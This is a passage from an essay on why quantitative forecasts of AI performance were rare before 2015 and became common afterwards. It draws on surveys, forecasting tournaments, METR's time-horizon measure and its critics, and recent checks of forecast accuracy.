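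Muehlhauser's experience suggests that the searches were incomplete even for human-level AI. While reading histories and original sources, he came across several forecasts that qualified for the existing collection but weren't in it, and he suspected that there were many more. Ecologists have a way to estimate such a total. If one search finds 12 forecasts, an independent search finds 10, and 3 of them appear in both, the estimated total is

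12 × 10 / 3 = 40

In this invented example, the two searches together would have found only 19 of about 40 forecasts. Nobody seems to have tried this with the proceedings of speech, translation and vision conferences, where most of the missing forecasts would be.

The objection rules out saying that performance forecasts didn't exist, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole difference between AI and hardware. Engineers didn't need to search old proceedings for the chip roadmap, because it was regularly used and revised. If similar forecasts for translation lay in papers that hardly anyone cited, other researchers were unlikely to correct or improve them. Grace also collected performance records from specialists in several fields, and her report contains far more past scores than predictions of future ones.

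### Comparing five fields

Each explanation implies that forecasts should be more common in fields that had what AI lacked. The table roughly describes the situation around 2010, and some entries are judgements.

| | Chess | Go | Speech | Vision | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale that includes people | Yes | Yes | Only on each test | Rarely | No |
| Steady record of scores | Since 1967 | Long but rough | Many short series | Since 2007 | No |
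| Well-known early failure | Simon's 1957 prediction | No | DARPA's 1970s project | MIT's 1966 summer project | Several |
| Gains from known methods | Steady | Fairly steady | In bursts | Steady, then slowing | Unclear |
| Someone who needed numbers | IBM, prize sponsors | Few people | DARPA | Few people | Few people |
| Easy to settle a forecast | Yes | Yes | If it names a test | If it names a test | No |
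| Performance forecasts | Many | A few | Several, plus targets | Hardly any | Hardly any |

Of the explanations compared here, caution after failed predictions fits the evidence worst. Simon's failed prediction about chess was among the most famous in AI, yet people forecast chess more than anything else. In the early 1970s, DARPA funded a five-year speech project that many saw as a failure. According to a questioner at the 1984 panel, support for speech research then fell sharply, though Ohlander attributed this to changing priorities at the agency. Forecasts and targets for speech returned anyway. Fear of embarrassment may still explain why so few researchers gave dates for human-level AI, where a failed forecast would be more conspicuous and no intermediate score could show partial progress.

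The lack of a common scale explains the scarcity better. Forecasters predicted playing strength in chess and Go, which had such a scale, but for general AI, which had none, they predicted only when it would arrive. Yet having a score didn't lead to many forecasts in computer vision. PASCAL had six years of results, about as much as a cautious forecaster would need for a short extrapolation, and hardly anyone made one.

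Speech and vision are the most useful pair of fields for judging whether demand from customers led to more forecasts. Both had error measures and public contests, but in speech DARPA wanted to know what its money would achieve by a particular year. Speech also had numerical targets and many more forecasts. However, speech researchers had been running official tests since the 1980s, so they had much longer to notice a trend, which may also explain the difference.

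We can't tell from the table whether the scale, the steady record or the ease of settling a forecast mattered most. Chess and Go had all three and general AI had none, so the pattern would look the same if only one of them mattered. The need for new ideas is also hard to separate from these, since general AI lacked an agreed method as well as a measure. With five fields and six conditions, many combinations would fit. The table may also leave out some causes. Chess, unlike finding objects in photographs, had a world champion whom millions of people could name, which made newspapers and gamblers interested in when a computer would win.

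A change within one field is more informative, because the people and the problem stay much the same. Speech researchers had already used word error rates for well over a decade when DARPA began EARS in 2002 and set yearly targets. After the programme ended, no similar public schedule for English telephone speech seems to have replaced those targets. DARPA had added a steady test and a reason to care about later scores, but because it added both at once, even this case can't show which mattered more.

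## What made performance forecasts common after 2015?

In 2015, forecasters of AI scores had no current collection of past results, few places to register a forecast and hardly anyone willing to pay for one. By 2026 they had data, places to register forecasts and paying clients, as well as a common scale for comparing models released seven years apart. These conditions arrived in different years, so checking when forecasts followed gives a rough test of the explanations for the earlier shortage.

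### The first collections of scores

Grace had to gather records field by field for her 2013 study. In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation published an online notebook charting the best scores over time on many AI tests, from Atari games to translation, and invited readers to add more. That November a group based at Stanford University published the first AI Index report, which tracked a smaller set of tests alongside investment and publications. One of its charts showed the error rate for labelling photographs falling from 28.5 percent in 2010 to under 2.5 percent.

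Both projects mainly recorded the past, and few forecasts followed at first. Some of the earliest came from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher then at Oxford. In January 2017 he published predictions for the coming year with a confidence level for each, and scored the ones he had made before. Several concerned Atari games, for which DeepMind had created a scale based on human play:

score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

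A forecaster also had to decide how to combine scores from different games. In DeepMind's 2015 results, one method scored 2,539 percent on Video Pinball and about zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Video Pinball alone added 52 percentage points to the average over 49 games, so the median was a steadier measure to forecast.

Vision researchers could have made the same kind of forecast from the PASCAL results in 2010. Brundage had better records, but unlike them, he also had a reason to make forecasts, because he studied how governments should prepare for AI.

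### The 2016 survey and its milestones

In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Besides the usual question about human-level AI, the team asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, most of them much narrower than those in earlier surveys.

Scott Alexander and a panel of judges graded the milestones in 2023. By his count in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts in the original survey had predicted six too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than respondents expected, and some had already happened before anyone answered.

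| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
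| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The last two dates are later than Alexander's article, and they change the comparison. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human had scored 90. The 2016 respondents' predictions were about 26 years too late for the Putnam and 40 years too late for theorems. The 2022 respondents' predictions were 2 years too late for the Putnam and 11 for theorems. The 2022 respondents were therefore better than the 2016 respondents at predicting milestones in mathematics, but worse at predicting those in language.

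The 2016 survey looked so accurate in 2023 partly because Alexander graded it before its later forecast dates had arrived. Unlike a forecast of 2020, which could already have failed, a forecast of 2066 could be shown wrong by then only if AI had reached the milestone more than forty years early.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. The median shift in their dates between the surveys was three years. The dates would have moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same waiting time, and

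 zero years if they had kept the same dates. ChatGPT, released three months after the 2022 survey ended, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Forecasts also still depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation. In a larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the first date was 2047 and the second was still as late as 2116.

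### Forecasts that somebody paid for

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money. It had 111 questions about AI benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

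To look for bias, Prieto checked how much probability the forecasters had placed below each actual result. Without bias, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. They were spread evenly across all questions combined, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though chance could explain that.

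So the many earlier hardware forecasts hadn't made hardware easier to predict. But some of the hardware questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and are weak evidence of how much computing is available for AI.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus gives a score of zero for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, and a higher score for putting more of it near the result. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions due in about two years than on those due within one, and having more forecasters on a question did not improve accuracy.

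In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were new and very difficult for the models of the time. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams in 57 subjects.

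| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Both results were far outside the range forecasters had thought likely. The forecasters also somewhat underestimated progress on recognising actions in video, and overestimated it on recognising images altered to fool the program.

On the day the MATH question closed, Google announced Minerva, a model that raised the best score from 7 percent to 50. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 13 percent would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following years. Steinhardt had separately paid a group with a strong record, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50 percent by 2026.

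Steinhardt had thought even Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were too optimistic. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June and explained them by listing the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. The results, 70 percent on MATH and 86 percent on MMLU, fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but Steinhardt could at least see afterwards from his list that he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more text.

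The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results were:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
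|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters more so. This may be due to a habit Sempere had warned about. Predicting little change works well for most short-term questions, so people with good records may have learned to do it, but it fails when something changes quickly. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the latest trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Chess forecasters also failed to beat trend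 extrapolation in the 1980s and 1990s.

The tournament also made it possible to test whether short-term accuracy could help decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, an approach the organisers of older surveys had never tried. Disappointingly, accuracy on the settled questions barely correlated with views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

### A common scale for tasks

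Benchmarks such as MATH were useful only briefly. By 2025 the best models answered nearly all its problems correctly, and a score on MATH couldn't be converted into a score on a harder test. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *50 percent time horizon* as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

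METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 1 completes half of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

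This is Elo's formula with a task in place of the opponent. The task's rating is the logarithm of the human time, and the model's rating is the logarithm of its horizon. Like chess players who have faced different opponents, two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as people have done both sets of tasks. This let METR put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex software.

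The time horizons of the best models rose roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues wrote that if this trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. This is close to a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, at least in programming. But it also predicts performance in the years before then, so someone who doubted it in 2025 could check in 2026 whether it was on course.

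The forecast depends on which part of the record one extends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes. Extending it to the end of 2026 gives very different answers:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
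| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

### Objections to the time horizon

METR's graph became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Many people posted the graph as evidence that AI would soon replace office workers, a much broader claim than the data support.

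Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It acknowledges this limit in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. It found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at different levels, so a two-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply a two-hour horizon in law or housework.

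The tasks are also tidier than real work. Each has complete instructions, and a program can check the answer. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The people METR timed were new to the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code well.

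Critics also point out that an assistant that fails half the time is not much use. METR publishes an 80 percent horizon as well, which is shorter but has grown at about the same rate. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require far more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

Another objection is that exponential growth might be the wrong curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date). It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and nobody can tell from data before a slowdown where the curve would level off. That is reasonable for describing the past, but growth could still slow later. A speed-up could matter just as much. In one forecasting model built on time horizons, changing the assumption about how much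 easier each further doubling becomes can move the predicted date of an AI that fully replaces programmers from 2028 to 2050.

The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR enlarged its collection, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models hadn't changed. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised estimates for recent models by as much as a quarter; estimates for older models changed less. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

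Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Claiming that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale with equal steps of improvement, just as the degrees on a thermometer are equal steps of temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has this property. Doubling a model's time horizon from one minute to two may be a much smaller or much larger achievement than doubling it from one week to two. The Elo scale has the same problem, since nobody can show that going from 1200 to 1400 takes as much additional chess ability as going from 2600 to 2800. Elo ratings still worked for forecasting because programs gained points at a fairly steady rate. Lewis's argument therefore counts against claims about how much AI has improved, but less against a forecast that a model will reach a 40-hour horizon by a stated date.

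### How accurate are recent forecasts?

Late in 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. They were mostly fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
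|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
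| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. They were somewhat easier to make than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced its model o3 around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-bench score to 72 percent. The respondents were also more optimistic about AI than most people, which helps in a year of fast progress. But those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

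Forecasts of time horizons have erred in both directions. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's scale at the time. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with the historical 210, but Greenblatt concluded that a very large jump hadn't happened (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

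Cotra, who had since joined METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The estimate's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, however, so it was of little use for checking a forecast.

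The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May. The best 80 percent horizon was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which the slow trend since 2019 would complete by about August 2027. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply, or doubted that the trend would hold for long tasks. Their median for human-level AI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defined human-level AI as an affordable system that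 outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs.

By November there was evidence that progress had sped up. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. NIST's changing speech tests could have been linked in a similar way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

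Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But if the estimate is right, anyone who extended the earlier trend in October 2025 would have predicted only half of Anthropic's progress over the next year. A forecaster now has to predict how much AI will speed up AI research and how much computing power companies will buy.

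### Scores and practical effects

In the AI Digest survey, forecasts of scores were clearly better than forecasts of practical effects. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and the forecast of public concern was more than three times too high. Even Cotra, who came third out of 421, predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. An out-of-date starting figure accounts for about two fifths of the survey's shortfall on revenue. The companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and growth at the rate the median respondent expected would have taken it to $22 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", which it did.

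Forecasts were even less accurate in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

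Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 percent of the programmers were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the new trial likely underestimates its benefit. Even a precise forecast of productivity can therefore be hard to check.

METR's newest tests show a similar gap between checkable tasks and work that depends on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, including one that required models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

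The advantage of benchmark forecasts is recent, though. In the 2019 tournament, forecasters showed a clear bias on benchmarks and hardly any on economic measures, and in 2022 forecasters badly misjudged scores on the MATH benchmark. The better forecasts for 2025 covered only one year and five benchmarks.

### Which missing condition mattered?

| What had been missing | Who supplied it | What followed |
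|---|---|---|
| A place for short-term forecasts | Metaculus, 2015 | Scattered questions, such as the one on Go |
| Collected records | Electronic Frontier Foundation and AI Index, 2017 | A few forecasts, including some of Brundage's |
| Somebody to pay | Open Philanthropy, 2019; Steinhardt, 2021 | The first large sets of scored forecasts |
| Predictable gains from known methods | Research on scaling laws, 2020 | Forecasts of how the next models would perform |
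| A scale covering many tasks | METR, 2025 | Forecasts of time horizons |

The timing best fits the explanation based on demand. When a foundation paid for the first large tournament, Metaculus had been open for about four years and the records had been public for two. The lack of a general scale can't have been the main obstacle, because hundreds of people forecast results on individual benchmarks before METR proposed such a scale. The scale mattered more for linking short-term forecasts to human-level AI.

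The forecasts for 2022 were embarrassingly wrong, yet more people made forecasts afterwards. This again suggests that caution after failed predictions is a poor explanation for why there were so few earlier forecasts. Steinhardt and Cotra published their own mistakes and tried again. It probably helped that they gave probabilities and short deadlines, so that a miss looked like a measurement of their skill instead of a broken promise.

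The comparison is weak because AI itself was changing. AlphaGo and then ChatGPT made many more people care how good the next system would be, and that interest could have produced the money, the records and the forecasts together. The 2019 tournament came three years before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain it. Open Philanthropy was already worried about the risks of advanced AI, and hardly anyone wanted forecasts for that reason in 2005.

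That demand has since become more practical. In 2023 Sempere complained that AI forecasts weren't tied to decisions. By 2026 Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold that would be met if the company either observed AI doubling the pace of progress or expected it to, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Early in November the company wrote in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.
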